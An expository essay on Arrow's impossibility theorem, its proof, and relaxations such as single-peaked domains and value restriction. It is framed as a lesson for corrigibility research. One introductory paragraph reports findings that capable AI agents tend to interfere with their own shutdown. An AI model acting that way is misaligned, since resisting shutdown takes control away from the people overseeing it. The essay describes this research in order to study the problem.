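# How social choice theorists relaxed Arrow's axioms, and how to judge relaxed axioms in corrigibility theory

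## Arrow's theorem and where its proof uses each condition

Arrow's impossibility theorem is the founding result of modern social choice theory, the study of how a group can combine its members' preferences into a collective decision. It concerns methods that take each person's ranking of some alternatives, such as candidates or budgets, and return a single ranking for the group. The economist Kenneth Arrow published the theorem in 1950. He listed a few conditions that an acceptable method ought to meet, none of which looks demanding, and proved that no method meets them all when there are three or more alternatives.

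Anyone who accepts the proof has to give up at least one condition, but the theorem does not determine which. A *relaxation* weakens or drops a condition so that the theorem no longer applies. Removing the contradiction is not enough to justify a relaxation, because dropping any of Arrow's conditions would remove it. A relaxation with nothing else in its favour is *ad hoc*. Social choice theorists have been proposing relaxations for seventy-five years, and we can learn from which ones became standard and which only reintroduced the problem in a new form.

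The same question has come up in research on artificial intelligence. *Corrigibility* is an agent's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it, without resisting or manipulating them. The *shutdown problem* is to design an agent that shuts down when those people tell it to, does not try to influence whether they tell it, and is otherwise competent. Researchers have proved that, under plausible assumptions, useful agents will tend to interfere with their own shutdown. Others have replied by proposing to give up one of the assumptions, which is a relaxation in the same sense as the replies to Arrow.

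### Condorcet's cycle

The difficulty already shows up with three voters and three alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) uses these rankings:

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose the group compares the alternatives two at a time and ranks one above the other when most voters prefer it. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C. But voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A. The majority preference therefore forms a cycle, and whichever alternative the group picks, two of the three voters prefer the same other alternative. Each voter's ranking is consistent, so the inconsistency comes from the method of combining them.

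The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern, now called a Condorcet cycle, in 1785. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow began with the same example, using disarmament, cold war and hot war as the three alternatives. He added that the pattern had appeared in pure form in recent Congresses, which had to choose among no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

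Condorcet, Jean-Charles de Borda and later writers such as Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) studied how particular voting methods behave. Arrow instead started with properties that one might want a method to have and looked for the methods that have them. This let him reach a conclusion about every method, including those nobody has thought of yet.

### The five conditions

A ranking is *complete* if, for every two alternatives, it places one above the other or ties them. It is *transitive* if, whenever x is at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, x is at least as high as z. A *profile* is a list of rankings, one for each person, over the same alternatives. Arrow assumed that each person's ranking is complete and transitive, with ties allowed. There are 13 such rankings of three alternatives, so three people can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. A *social welfare function*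 is a rule that assigns a group ranking to every profile in its *domain*, the set of profiles it must cover. Profiles contain only rankings, with no information about how strongly anyone prefers one alternative to another, because Arrow thought that comparing strengths of preference between people had no meaning.

In the form that textbooks now use, the conditions are these:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every logically possible profile.
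- **Social ordering.** The group ranking is always complete and transitive.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x strictly above y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).** The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

IIA, the hardest of these conditions to understand, compares two profiles. In the table above, voter 1 prefers A to C, while voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The same is true if the three voters instead rank the alternatives BAC, CAB and BCA, since only B's position has changed. IIA therefore requires the group to rank A and C the same way in both profiles.

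Arrow's theorem is that no social welfare function meets all five conditions when there are three or more alternatives and a finite population of at least two people.

Each condition is necessary for the contradiction. Pairwise majority voting meets all of them except social ordering, and a rule that copies one person's ranking meets all except non-dictatorship. Without Weak Pareto, the group can adopt one fixed ranking whatever its members think, an example given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Without IIA, the group can vote by points for first place, second place and so on. Without unrestricted domain, it can use majority voting on narrower domains where cycles never occur. An advocate of any relaxation can therefore point to a rule it makes possible, so the existence of such a rule is not enough to justify the relaxation.

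The restriction to three or more alternatives also matters, because majority voting is hard to fault when there are only two. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) presents Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, with two alternatives and an odd number of voters, majority voting is the only rule that always yields one winner, treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike, and never makes a winning alternative lose because it gained support.

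Textbooks often describe Arrow's theorem as a generalisation of Condorcet's cycle. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) proved this directly in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, showing that any rule which meets the other four conditions must, like majority voting, produce a cycle at some profile. They extended a proof by D'Antoni, which covered the case without ties, and strengthened the result by showing that some profile yields a cycle through all the alternatives, however many there are. In such a cycle, no alternative has an overall position, such as first or second place.

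### Arrow's reasons

After listing his conditions, Arrow wrote that they "are of course value judgments and could be called into question". Mathematicians call such conditions axioms, but Arrow did not offer them as self-evident truths. A condition that rests on a value judgment is only as good as the reason for it, so the reasons deserve as much attention as the conditions.

The reason for requiring unrestricted domain is that people choose a voting method before they know what the voters will want. In his 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values*, Arrow argued that without prior knowledge of tastes, the rule has to work for every possible combination of preferences. This argument doesn't apply when the relevant tastes are known in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people dividing a pie, each known to care only about the size of his own slice. Their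 rule doesn't need to handle anyone who prefers a smaller slice.

Arrow's 1950 paper already required the rule to cover only the "admissible" rankings, those consistent with what is known in advance. He then showed that the usual assumption of self-interest helps little. Suppose two people share ten units each of two goods, and the three alternatives give the first person 5 and 1, 4 and 2, or 3 and 3 units, with the second person taking the remainder. No alternative gives either person more of both goods than another, so each person could rank the three in any order, depending on how he values one good against the other. Self-interest reduces the set of possible profiles in general, but it doesn't exclude any ranking of these three alternatives.

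Arrow first defended social ordering as a matter of rationality. A rational individual ranks the alternatives once and then takes the highest one available, and Arrow wanted a community to do the same. In 1954 James Buchanan objected that this transfers a property of individual choice to a group, which is not an individual. In the 1963 second edition of his book, Arrow gave a different reason: transitivity makes the final choice independent of the path that leads to it. Charles Plott later developed this idea. In the three-voter cycle, suppose a committee chooses from {A, B}, then from {B, C}, and then between the two winners. It picks A, then B, and finally A. If it had started with {A, C} and {B, C} instead, it would have picked C, then B, and finally B, so whoever sets the agenda determines the outcome. Preventing this seems a much better reason for the condition than the appeal to rationality,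 because it identifies a specific harm and doesn't require treating a group as a person.

Arrow's 1950 list had two conditions in place of weak Pareto. Under the first, if an alternative rises in people's rankings and nothing else changes, it must stay above any alternative the group already ranked it above. Under the second, which he called citizens' sovereignty, the rule must not fix the group's ranking of any pair in advance. He derived unanimity from these two conditions and IIA. By citizens' sovereignty, there is some profile at which the group ranks x above y. If x then moves to the top of everyone's list, the first condition keeps x above y in the group ranking. Everyone now prefers x to y, so by IIA the group must rank x above y whenever everyone does. These conditions are meant to make the group ranking follow its members' wishes, an aim Arrow thought beyond argument "except perhaps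 on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want".

Non-dictatorship needs the least defence. Arrow granted that a dictatorship can be consistent in its choices, but he excluded it because he was looking for collective methods. The formal condition can also exclude a method that is collective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a committee of three that votes by majority, where one member, Zelig, has no views of his own and always adopts those of whoever sits closest. Zelig is always on the winning side, so he fits the definition of a dictator although he influences nothing. On an unrestricted domain he no longer fits it, because the domain includes profiles in which he disagrees with both other members and is outvoted. Non-dictatorship therefore depends on the domain condition to express what Arrow wanted, and anyone who narrows the domain has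 to check that it still does.

IIA has the most contested defence. Arrow asked his readers to imagine an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have filed their rankings. He argued that the officials should strike out the dead candidate's name and go by the order of those who remain. He then showed that a familiar method fails this standard. In his example, three voters award 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for first to fourth place. Two of them rank the candidates x, y, z, w, and the third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points against 8 for z. But if the officials delete y, whom every voter ranks below x, and count again, x and z tie.

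The example is persuasive, but it may not support IIA. When a candidate dies, the list of available options shrinks and voters' preferences stay the same, whereas IIA compares two profiles in which people have different preferences over the same list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theorem reports a long dispute over whether Arrow confused two conditions here, and describes as surprising how little has been written over the decades to justify IIA. In 1963 Arrow added that a rule should draw only on observable preferences, and that nobody can observe preferences among options that are not on offer. This argument does not cover a candidate who is on the ballot. In the 2000 presidential election, voters' opinions of Ralph Nader were as observable as their opinions of George W. Bush and Al Gore, but under IIA their opinions of Nader must not affect how the group ranks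 Bush against Gore.

Later writers have given other reasons for IIA. Iain McLean defends it by arguing that methods which violate it give voters a reason to misstate their preferences. Maskin, in *A Modified Version of Arrow's IIA Condition*, values it because it rules out vote-splitting, in which two similar candidates divide their supporters and let a third win. Unlike the story of the dead candidate, these reasons identify purposes that a weaker condition can be checked against.

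### The proof: power spreads from one pair to all

Of the theorem's many proofs, the one that tracks groups whose shared preferences become the social preference shows most clearly what each condition contributes. This section follows the version in *Arrow's Theorem by Arrow Theory* (Abramsky 2014), which gives a standard account before recasting it in more abstract terms. The proof assumes a rule that meets unrestricted domain, social ordering, Weak Pareto and IIA, and shows that the rule has a dictator.

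A group of people G is *decisive for x over y* if the group ranking puts x strictly above y whenever everyone in G strictly prefers x to y and everyone else strictly prefers y to x.

The whole population is a decisive group, so at least one exists. This follows from Weak Pareto, under which the social ranking places x above y if everyone prefers x to y.

Suppose that a group G is decisive for x over y, and take any third alternative z. Consider a profile in which members of G rank x above y and y above z, while everyone else ranks y above z and z above x. Unrestricted domain guarantees that the rule covers this profile.

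1. G prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x, so the group ranks x above y.
2. Everyone prefers y to z, so by Weak Pareto the group ranks y above z.
3. By transitivity the group ranks x above z.

But in this profile only the members of G prefer x to z, so their preference has prevailed even though we never assumed that G was decisive for that pair. IIA extends this result to other profiles. Because the social ranking of x and z may depend only on how people rank x against z, it must place x above z in every profile where G prefers x to z and the rest disagree, wherever people rank y. So G is decisive for x over z as well.

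A matching argument replaces x with z. Let G rank z, x, y and everyone else y, z, x. The group ranks z above x by unanimity and x above y by G's power, so it ranks z above y, which only G prefers. G's power over one pair therefore gives it power over any pair with the same first or second member. Repeating the two moves extends this power to every pair. For example, G can go from x over y to x over z, then to y over z, and then to y over x, which reverses the original pair. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) calls this result the field-expansion lemma.

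The remaining step removes the assumption that everyone outside G is opposed. Suppose everyone in G prefers x to y, and the others have any preferences between the two. Construct a second profile in which G ranks x above z above y, and everyone else puts z above both x and y, keeping their own order between x and y. The group ranking puts x above z, because G prevails when everyone else is opposed, and z above y by unanimity, so it puts x above y. Everyone ranks x and y the same way in both profiles, so by IIA the group ranking also puts x above y in the original. The group ranking therefore follows G on every pair where G's members agree.

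Nothing so far is objectionable. Under majority voting with three voters, for example, any two voters are decisive for every pair of alternatives. The problem arises in the next step of the proof.

### The proof: a decisive group shrinks to one person

Take a decisive group G with at least two members and divide it into two parts, G1 and G2, each with at least one person in it. Consider the following profile, which unrestricted domain again obliges the rule to cover:

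| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G1 | x y z |
| G2 | y z x |
| Everyone else | z x y |

All of G prefers y to z, so the group ranks y above z. Because the group ranking is complete, either y is strictly above x or x is at least level with y.

Suppose the group ranks y above x. Only the members of G2 prefer y to x; everyone else, including G1, prefers x to y. By IIA, the group must then rank y above x in every profile where opinion on x and y divides this way, so G2 is decisive for y over x. This decisiveness then extends to every other pair.

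Suppose instead that society ranks x at least as high as y. Since society ranks y above z, it must also rank x above z, by transitivity. Only the members of G1 prefer x to z, so by IIA G1 is decisive for x over z, and by the same argument as before it is decisive over every other pair.

Either way, a part of G has all of G's power. This step needs completeness to rule out other cases. It also needs full transitivity, so that if the collective ranking has x and y tied and y above z, it must also have x above z. A rule that guaranteed transitivity only for strict preferences could leave x and z tied, and this step would fail.

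The profile is Condorcet's cycle with groups of people in place of single voters, and with three people the match is exact. Let G be voters 1 and 2, who are jointly decisive under majority voting. Splitting G gives the profile ABC, BCA, CAB. The majority ranks A above B and B above C, so a transitive ranking would have to put A above C, even though only voter 1 prefers A to C. Majority voting avoids giving one voter that much power by putting C above A, which creates the cycle.

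If the rule meets social ordering, one of the two parts must be decisive. If that part has two or more members, it can be divided again. Halving a population of a million reaches a single person in at most twenty rounds. That person is decisive alone, so society strictly prefers one option to another whenever he does, whatever anyone else thinks. This makes him a dictator, so the rule violates non-dictatorship.

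The last part of the proof assumes that the population is finite, which is not one of the five conditions. An infinite population can be split forever without reaching a single individual. *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) reports Peter Fishburn's proof that Arrow's conditions do not force a dictator when there are infinitely many individuals. The same paper cites a result by Mihara that this exception disappears if the voting method must be one a computer could carry out. The exception has little practical use, since actual electorates are finite, but it shows that a proof can depend on an assumption that is easy to overlook because it isn't listed among the conditions.

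Arrow's own 1950 proof, which he wrote out for two people, has the same core. He first showed that if person 1 prevails over person 2 on any one pair, he prevails on every pair and is a dictator. To avoid that, the group must declare a tie whenever the two disagree. Now let person 1 rank x, y, z and person 2 rank z, x, y. Both prefer x to y, so x is above y. They disagree about y and z, so those are tied, and by transitivity x is above z. But they also disagree about x and z, so those must be tied, which is a contradiction. Declaring a tie whenever they disagree is the most natural compromise for two people, but it violates transitivity.

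### The conditions, their uses and their purposes

The table below shows where the proof uses each condition and Arrow's reasons for the condition. It splits social ordering into its two parts because the proof uses them in different places, and it includes the two background assumptions.

| Condition | Step that needs it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Supplies the profiles that spread a group's power, and the cyclic profile that splits the group | People can adopt the rule before anyone knows what the voters want |
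| Social ordering: completeness | In the split, leaves only two cases: y above x, or x at least level with y | The group can compare any two alternatives it faces |
| Social ordering: transitivity | Links two comparisons to yield a third, both in the spread and in the split | The choice does not depend on the order in which the group takes up the alternatives |
| Weak Pareto | Makes the whole population decisive; supplies the unanimous comparison in the spread | The group ranking follows the wishes of its members |
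| IIA | Turns a group's success in one profile into power across all profiles | Unavailable options do not affect the choice; for later writers, less vote-splitting and less strategic voting |
| Non-dictatorship | Contradicts the last step, where one person is decisive | The method is a collective one |
| Three or more alternatives | Supplies the third alternative that both the spread and the split require | None; a fact about the choice at hand |
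| Finite population | Brings the splitting to an end | None; a fact about the group |

A table like this is the first thing to draw up for any impossibility theorem, before considering any proposed way out. The middle column helps check whether a relaxation changes anything, since weakening a condition does not help if the weaker version still supports every step of the proof. Unrestricted domain is the clearest case, because each step involves only three alternatives at a time. If a restriction excludes thousands of profiles but lets people rank some three alternatives in any way, one person still settles every comparison among those three, as with Arrow's two selfish consumers.

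The middle column also helps show which rules a relaxation permits. Abramsky distinguishes the unanimity condition in the list above from a milder one, which says only that the group must not rank y above x when everyone prefers x. The milder condition is enough to spread power from pair to pair, but not to make the whole population decisive in the first place, so the proof cannot start and the theorem no longer holds. However, the rules that meet the milder condition and the other four include a useless one that declares all alternatives tied in every profile.

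The right-hand column lists what the group loses if it drops each condition. Weak Pareto serves a purpose that hardly anyone would give up. The purpose of unrestricted domain depends on what people know about the voters, so it may be important in one application and irrelevant in another. IIA has acquired several purposes over the years, and a weaker condition might serve only some of them. It helps to write the purposes down before considering a particular escape from the theorem, because it is then tempting to dismiss the condition that rules out that escape as a technicality.

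The middle column describes only one proof, and other proofs of the theorem may use the conditions differently. Arrow's two-person argument uses transitivity on a tie between y and z, while Abramsky's proof uses it on a tie only if the rule declares x and y tied. A relaxation that blocks one proof may therefore leave another intact. Showing that it blocks every proof requires a rule that satisfies the weakened list of conditions.

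Arrow went through much the same exercise at the end of his paper. He rejected imposed and dictatorial rules, and he still held that comparisons of utility between people have no meaning. He admitted in a footnote that the rationality of the group ranking was the one remaining requirement that seemed to him at all in dispute, but the consequences of dropping it were so radical that he preferred to see what followed from keeping it. That left the range of preferences the rule must cover. He concluded that people's values would have to be similar enough to keep the troublesome profiles from arising, and that self-interest alone would not make them so. Duncan Black had already found that single-peaked preferences are similar enough for majority voting. Such preferences fall away on both sides of a favourite point along one ordering that everyone shares.

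## Restricting the domain to single-peaked preferences

Duncan Black published his result in 1948, two years before Arrow's theorem. He was studying committees that choose a quantity, such as a price or a tax rate. People's preferences about a quantity tend to have a simple shape. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) gives the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20%. It would surprise us if he ranked 70% second and 40% third.

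An *axis* is an arrangement of the alternatives along a line. A ranking is single-peaked on an axis if each step away from the favourite, in either direction, leads to a worse alternative than the one before. A profile is single-peaked if everyone's ranking is single-peaked on the same axis. People in such a profile can still disagree completely about which alternative is best.

### Black's theorem

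The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with three bears who have to agree on the temperature of a shared pot of porridge:

| Bear | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papa | Hot | Warm | Cold |
| Mama | Cold | Warm | Hot |
| Baby | Warm | Hot | Cold |

All three rankings are single-peaked on the axis cold, warm, hot. Mama and Baby prefer warm to hot, while Papa and Baby prefer warm and hot to cold. The majority ranking is therefore warm, hot, cold, with no cycle. The winner, warm, is the favourite of Baby, who is the *median voter* because equally many voters have favourites on either side of his.

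Black proved that if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked, majority voting gives an ordering with the median voter's favourite first.

The median favourite beats any colder alternative because a majority prefers it. This majority consists of the median voter and everyone else whose favourite is at least as hot, since the colder alternative is further from their own favourite on the same side. The same argument works against any hotter alternative.

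The rest of the ranking could still contain a cycle, so the proof needs a second step. For simplicity, suppose that nobody's ranking has ties. If three alternatives form a cycle, one of them lies between the other two on the axis. Call it b. Let a be the alternative that beats b, and let c be the alternative that beats a. One majority prefers a to b and another prefers c to a. Any two majorities of the same electorate share at least one voter, who must rank c first, a second and b last. Single-peaked preferences rule out this ranking because b lies between a and c.

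The median voter's favourite wins, but the rest of the group ranking need not match that voter's. Suppose three voters rank four alternatives abcd, bcda and cbad, all single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, d. The majority ranking is bcad, which differs from all three voters' rankings.

Majority voting always satisfies Weak Pareto and IIA, and Black's theorem shows that it also produces a social ordering when preferences are single-peaked. Non-dictatorship still needs checking, as the case of Zelig showed. Majority voting satisfies it if the domain is varied enough for each voter to lose sometimes. Black's restriction therefore lets a group keep all of Arrow's other conditions.

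### Where Arrow's proof breaks down

Among any three alternatives on an axis, nobody ranks the middle one last. This blocks the step of Arrow's proof that shows that a smaller part of a decisive group is also decisive. That step needs a profile made up of the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy. Each alternative comes last for somebody, so none of them can be in the middle of the axis, and the profile is outside the domain.

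The earlier step, in which power spreads from pair to pair, still partly works. To extend a group's power from x over y to x over z, the proof used a profile where the decisive group ranks xyz and everyone else ranks yzx. Nobody ranks y last, so this profile is allowed whenever y lies between x and z. The step from x over y to z over y is allowed when z lies between x and y. Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, report a theorem by Lars Ehlers and Ton Storcken that power spreads in these two ways on a single-peaked domain.

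Both steps keep the direction of the original comparison. If a group can impose a colder alternative over a hotter one, it gains the same power over other pairs, but always in favour of the colder alternative. In Arrow's proof, a group that could impose x over y also gained the power to impose y over x, which can't happen when preferences are single-peaked on an axis.

### Even numbers and phantom voters

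Black's theorem requires an odd number of voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two voters in which majority preference is not transitive. One voter ranks the alternatives CAB and the other BCA, and both rankings are single-peaked on the axis B, C, A. The voters disagree about A against B and about B against C, so both pairs tie under majority voting. Transitivity would require A and C to tie as well, but both voters prefer C to A.

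With an even number of voters, transitivity can fail only when there are ties. Strict majority preferences are still transitive, and at least one alternative never loses a majority vote to another. This could be enough for a committee that only needs a winner, but it doesn't meet Arrow's condition that the social preference be an ordering.

The repair is to add a *phantom voter*, a fixed ranking that the rule counts along with the real ones. Suppose the phantom ranks the alternatives CBA. Then C beats B by two votes to one, B beats A by two to one, and C beats A unanimously. Weak Pareto holds because the two real voters can outvote the phantom when they agree. IIA holds because the phantom's ranking never changes. The drawback is that the phantom breaks ties in favour of particular alternatives. If its ranking were BCA instead, B would win.

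Hervé Moulin introduced phantom voters in 1980. Le Breton and Weymark describe a general version with n real voters and n − 1 phantoms, so the total is always odd. If n is odd, half the phantoms can favour one end of the axis and half the other, which cancels them out and leaves ordinary majority voting.

Other phantoms give quite different rules. Suppose the three bears vote alongside two phantoms that always prefer colder porridge. If only one bear prefers the colder of two options, that option still wins by three votes to two. The hotter option wins only if all three bears prefer it. The axis thus allows each bear to be decisive for colder porridge but not for hotter porridge, so no bear is a dictator.

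Moulin studied strategic voting. Under the median rule, Mama has no reason to pretend that she likes hotter porridge, because that could only leave the result unchanged or move it further from what she wants. He proved that, on a fixed axis, the rules that treat all voters alike, never pick an option when everyone prefers another, and never reward misreporting are those that take the median of the n voters' favourites and n − 1 fixed points. Without a domain restriction, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that only dictatorships never reward misreporting once three or more alternatives can win. Single-peakedness therefore removes a second impossibility, which Black had not set out to solve, and this is some evidence that it isn't just a device for avoiding Arrow's.

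### Counting the profiles

Three voters with strict rankings of A, B and C can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, many of which the restriction to single-peaked preferences excludes.

On the axis A, B, C, the two rankings that put B last, ACB and CAB, are not single-peaked. Each of the three voters can hold any of the other four rankings, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 single-peaked profiles.

If any axis is allowed, only the choice of middle alternative matters. A profile is single-peaked on some axis whenever there is an alternative that nobody ranks last. Each of the three alternatives gives 64 such profiles, or 192 in total, but this counts a profile twice if all three voters rank the same alternative last, because nobody then ranks either of the other two last. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of these profiles for each alternative, or 24 altogether, which leaves 192 − 24 = 168. *On the Likelihood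 of Single-Peaked Preferences* (Lackner and Lackner, 2015) derives a general formula for three alternatives and n voters, 6 × 2ⁿ⁻¹ × (2ⁿ − 1), which also gives 168 when n is 3.

Amartya Sen proposed a broader condition in 1966, called *value restriction*. It requires that any three alternatives include one that nobody ranks last, one that nobody ranks first, or one that nobody ranks in the middle. With three voters and three alternatives, a profile fails exactly when each alternative appears once in each position. The first voter can have any of six rankings. The second must put every alternative in a different position than the first did, which leaves two rankings, and the third voter then has only one possible ranking. So 6 × 2 = 12 profiles fail and the other 204 pass.

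The 12 failures are the Condorcet cycles. In six of them, the voters' rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB in some order, and in the other six they are ACB, CBA and BAC, which form the reverse cycle.

| Domain | Profiles | Share of all profiles |
|---|---|---|
| All strict rankings | 216 | 100% |
| Value restriction | 204 | 94% |
| Single-peaked on some axis | 168 | 78% |
| Single-peaked on a fixed axis | 64 | 30% |

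By these numbers, value restriction looks like the better relaxation. Requiring single-peakedness on some axis excludes 48 profiles, of which only 12 produce majority cycles. One of the 36 harmless ones is ABC, ACB, BCA, for which the majority ranking is A, B, C.

But for three voters with strict rankings, value restriction just means that no cycle occurs. Anyone who proposes it still has to explain why the voters would avoid those 12 profiles. The explanation for single-peakedness is that everyone judges the alternatives along one dimension. Parts of value restriction can be explained too. For example, if people want a polluting factory as far as possible from their homes along a road, nobody ranks the middle one of three sites first. But value restriction as a whole has no single explanation of this kind.

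A fixed axis also restricts each voter's ranking separately, so an organiser who knows the axis can check one ballot at a time. The two larger domains restrict which rankings can occur together. For example, they allow any one or two of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, but not all three.

In 2008 Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin showed that if any voting rule meets five conditions on a domain, majority voting meets them there too. The rule must respect unanimity, treat voters alike, treat alternatives alike, satisfy a form of independence, and produce a clear winner in all but exceptional profiles. Where majority voting fails one of these conditions, no other rule meets all five. Many rules with phantom voters fall outside this result because they favour some alternatives over others. Majority voting is therefore the right rule to try first for a group that wants equal treatment of voters and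 alternatives.

### How narrow the condition becomes

With three alternatives, four of the six rankings are single-peaked on a given axis. The proportion falls quickly as the number of alternatives grows. The last-place alternative must be one of the two ends of the axis. Once it is removed, the next-to-last must be one of the two new ends. There are two choices at each stage until only the favourite is left, so m alternatives allow 2ᵐ⁻¹ single-peaked rankings out of m! (that is, m × (m − 1) × … × 1).

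| Alternatives | Single-peaked rankings | All rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 16 | 120 |
| 10 | 512 | 3,628,800 |

With ten alternatives, about one ranking in 7,000 is single-peaked on a given axis, and every voter must have one of these rankings. Lackner and Lackner calculated the probability that a profile is single-peaked on some axis if voters pick their rankings independently and at random. For three alternatives, it is 0.38 with five voters and 0.05 with ten. For five alternatives and five voters, it is below 0.0026.

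These probabilities assume that voters choose rankings at random, which real voters do not do, so they are not estimates for real elections. As Lackner and Lackner point out, the low probabilities mean that even a small set of real ballots is very unlikely to be single-peaked by chance. If a set is single-peaked, something about the voters or the alternatives probably explains it.

Single-peakedness is also a much stronger condition than a majority winner requires. Lackner and Lackner compare how often each occurs in a model where every possible tally of the votes is equally likely. As the number of voters grows, the probability that one of three candidates beats both others approaches 15/16, while the probability of a single-peaked profile approaches zero. Without any restriction, majority voting would often produce a winner but would not guarantee one.

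### How much variety the impossibility needs

Arrow regarded unrestricted domain as open to question. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2019), in *Arrow on domain conditions*, point out that he gave two chapters of *Social Choice and Individual Values* to what happens without it. In Chapter VI he considers selfish people dividing goods and reaches a negative conclusion. In Chapter VII he begins with Black's single-peaked preferences, under which majority voting works, and then discusses what he called the idealist position, in which everyone shares one view of the social good. He associated that position with Rousseau and Kant.

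To prove his theorem, Arrow originally required only one *free triple*, meaning three alternatives that people can rank in any way. In 1957 Julian Blau showed that this isn't enough when there are more than three alternatives.

Suppose Ann and Bob rank three holidays and two household chores. They may order the holidays and the chores however they like, but both always prefer every holiday to every chore. The group ranking puts all the holidays on top, following Ann's order for the holidays and Bob's for the chores. This rule satisfies social ordering, Weak Pareto and IIA, and neither Ann nor Bob is a dictator over all five alternatives. The holidays are a free triple, so the example meets Arrow's original condition but contradicts his conclusion.

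Blau repaired the theorem by requiring every triple to be free. Arrow's 1963 edition adopted unrestricted domain, which is simpler to state but stronger than the theorem requires.

In 1979 Ehud Kalai, Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite proved that a much weaker condition is enough. Suppose everyone has the same set of admissible rankings. The domain is *saturating* if these rankings differ on at least two pairs of alternatives and a chain of free triples links any two such pairs, with each triple sharing two alternatives with the next. On a saturating domain, any social welfare function that satisfies Weak Pareto and IIA has a dictator.

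Their proof applies Arrow's theorem to each free triple separately, which shows that each one has a dictator. Suppose one person dictates over w, x and y, and the next triple in the chain is x, y and z. If someone else dictated over that triple, both people would control the ranking of x against y, which is impossible when they disagree. So the same person dictates over both triples, and repeating the argument shows that this person dictates over the whole chain. Weak Pareto ensures that the group also agrees with the dictator on pairs that everyone ranks the same way.

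Arrow's impossibility result does not apply in either case: in Ann and Bob's, no chain connects the holidays to the chores, and a single-peaked domain has no free triples.

### Realistic restrictions that leave the impossibility in place

The chain argument applies to many of the preferences that economists consider normal. Suppose a town can provide different amounts of two public goods, parks and roads. Everyone wants more of both, and everyone likes a mixture of two packages at least as much as the worse of the two. These assumptions exclude many rankings, but they allow all six rankings of the following three packages. The first has 4 units of parks and 1 of roads, the second has 2 units of each, and the third has 1 of parks and 4 of roads. Someone who cares mostly about parks ranks them in that order. Someone who wants a balance puts the second package first. Someone who cares about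 the total puts that package last, since it has only 4 units and the others have 5. People with slightly different tastes have the remaining rankings, so the three packages are a free triple. Le Breton and Weymark show that several domains of preferences over public goods are saturating.

Assuming that people are selfish doesn't help much either. If goods are private and each person cares only about his own share, people no longer have the same admissible rankings, because each wants more for himself. The theorem of Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite therefore doesn't apply directly. But Barberà and colleagues report that Kim Border and others proved similar impossibilities for private goods, and that Le Breton and Weymark give a general version with a stronger chain condition. The difficulty is the same as in Arrow's example of two people sharing two goods, where selfishness didn't rule out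 any ranking of the three allocations.

Some economic domains allow rules without an overall dictator, but these rules are rarely attractive. Le Breton and Weymark give an example with two people and four alternatives. Person 1 always ranks the fourth alternative first, person 2 always ranks it last, and both may rank the other three in any way. The group can copy person 1's ranking of those three and put the fourth at the bottom, as person 2 wants. This rule satisfies every condition except unrestricted domain, but one person or the other dictates each comparison. The results are more mixed when a group only has to choose from the available options, without ranking every conceivable one. Here, Le Breton and Weymark describe several economic domains on which suitable versions of Arrow's conditions are compatible.

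Politics raises a similar problem, because most policies have more than one dimension. According to Aldrich, in *Duncan Black*, Black believed that his median voter theorem could grow into a general theory of politics, but he did not complete that generalisation. The natural extension is to give each voter an ideal point on a map and let his preferences decline with distance from it. Suppose a council has to set spending on parks and roads, in millions. Voter 1's ideal is 1 on each, voter 2's is 4 on parks and 1 on roads, and voter 3's is 1 on parks and 4 on roads. There are three proposals: A spends 1 on parks and 2 on roads, B spends 3 and 1, and C spends 2 and 3. The distances from each ideal point are as follows:

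| Voter | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | ABC |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 | BCA |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 | CAB |

This is Condorcet's cycle. Every voter still has a single ideal policy and likes other policies less the farther they are from it, but each proposal can now come last for someone.

The council could vote on one budget at a time. The median ideal is 1 for parks and 1 for roads, so the result would be voter 1's ideal. But voters 2 and 3 would both rather spend 2 on each, so a majority would want to replace it.

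Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a policy can survive every majority challenge only if the voters' ideals are arranged in a very special way. In the basic case, one voter's ideal must be at that policy, and the others must pair off in exactly opposite directions from it. Gerald Kramer found in 1973 that cycles arise very easily in such settings. Richard McKelvey showed that, when no policy survives every challenge, a suitable series of majority votes can typically lead from any policy to any other. This gives whoever sets the agenda the power that Arrow's transitivity condition was supposed to prevent. Barberà and colleagues add that cycles are widespread under other rules that compare policies in pairs.

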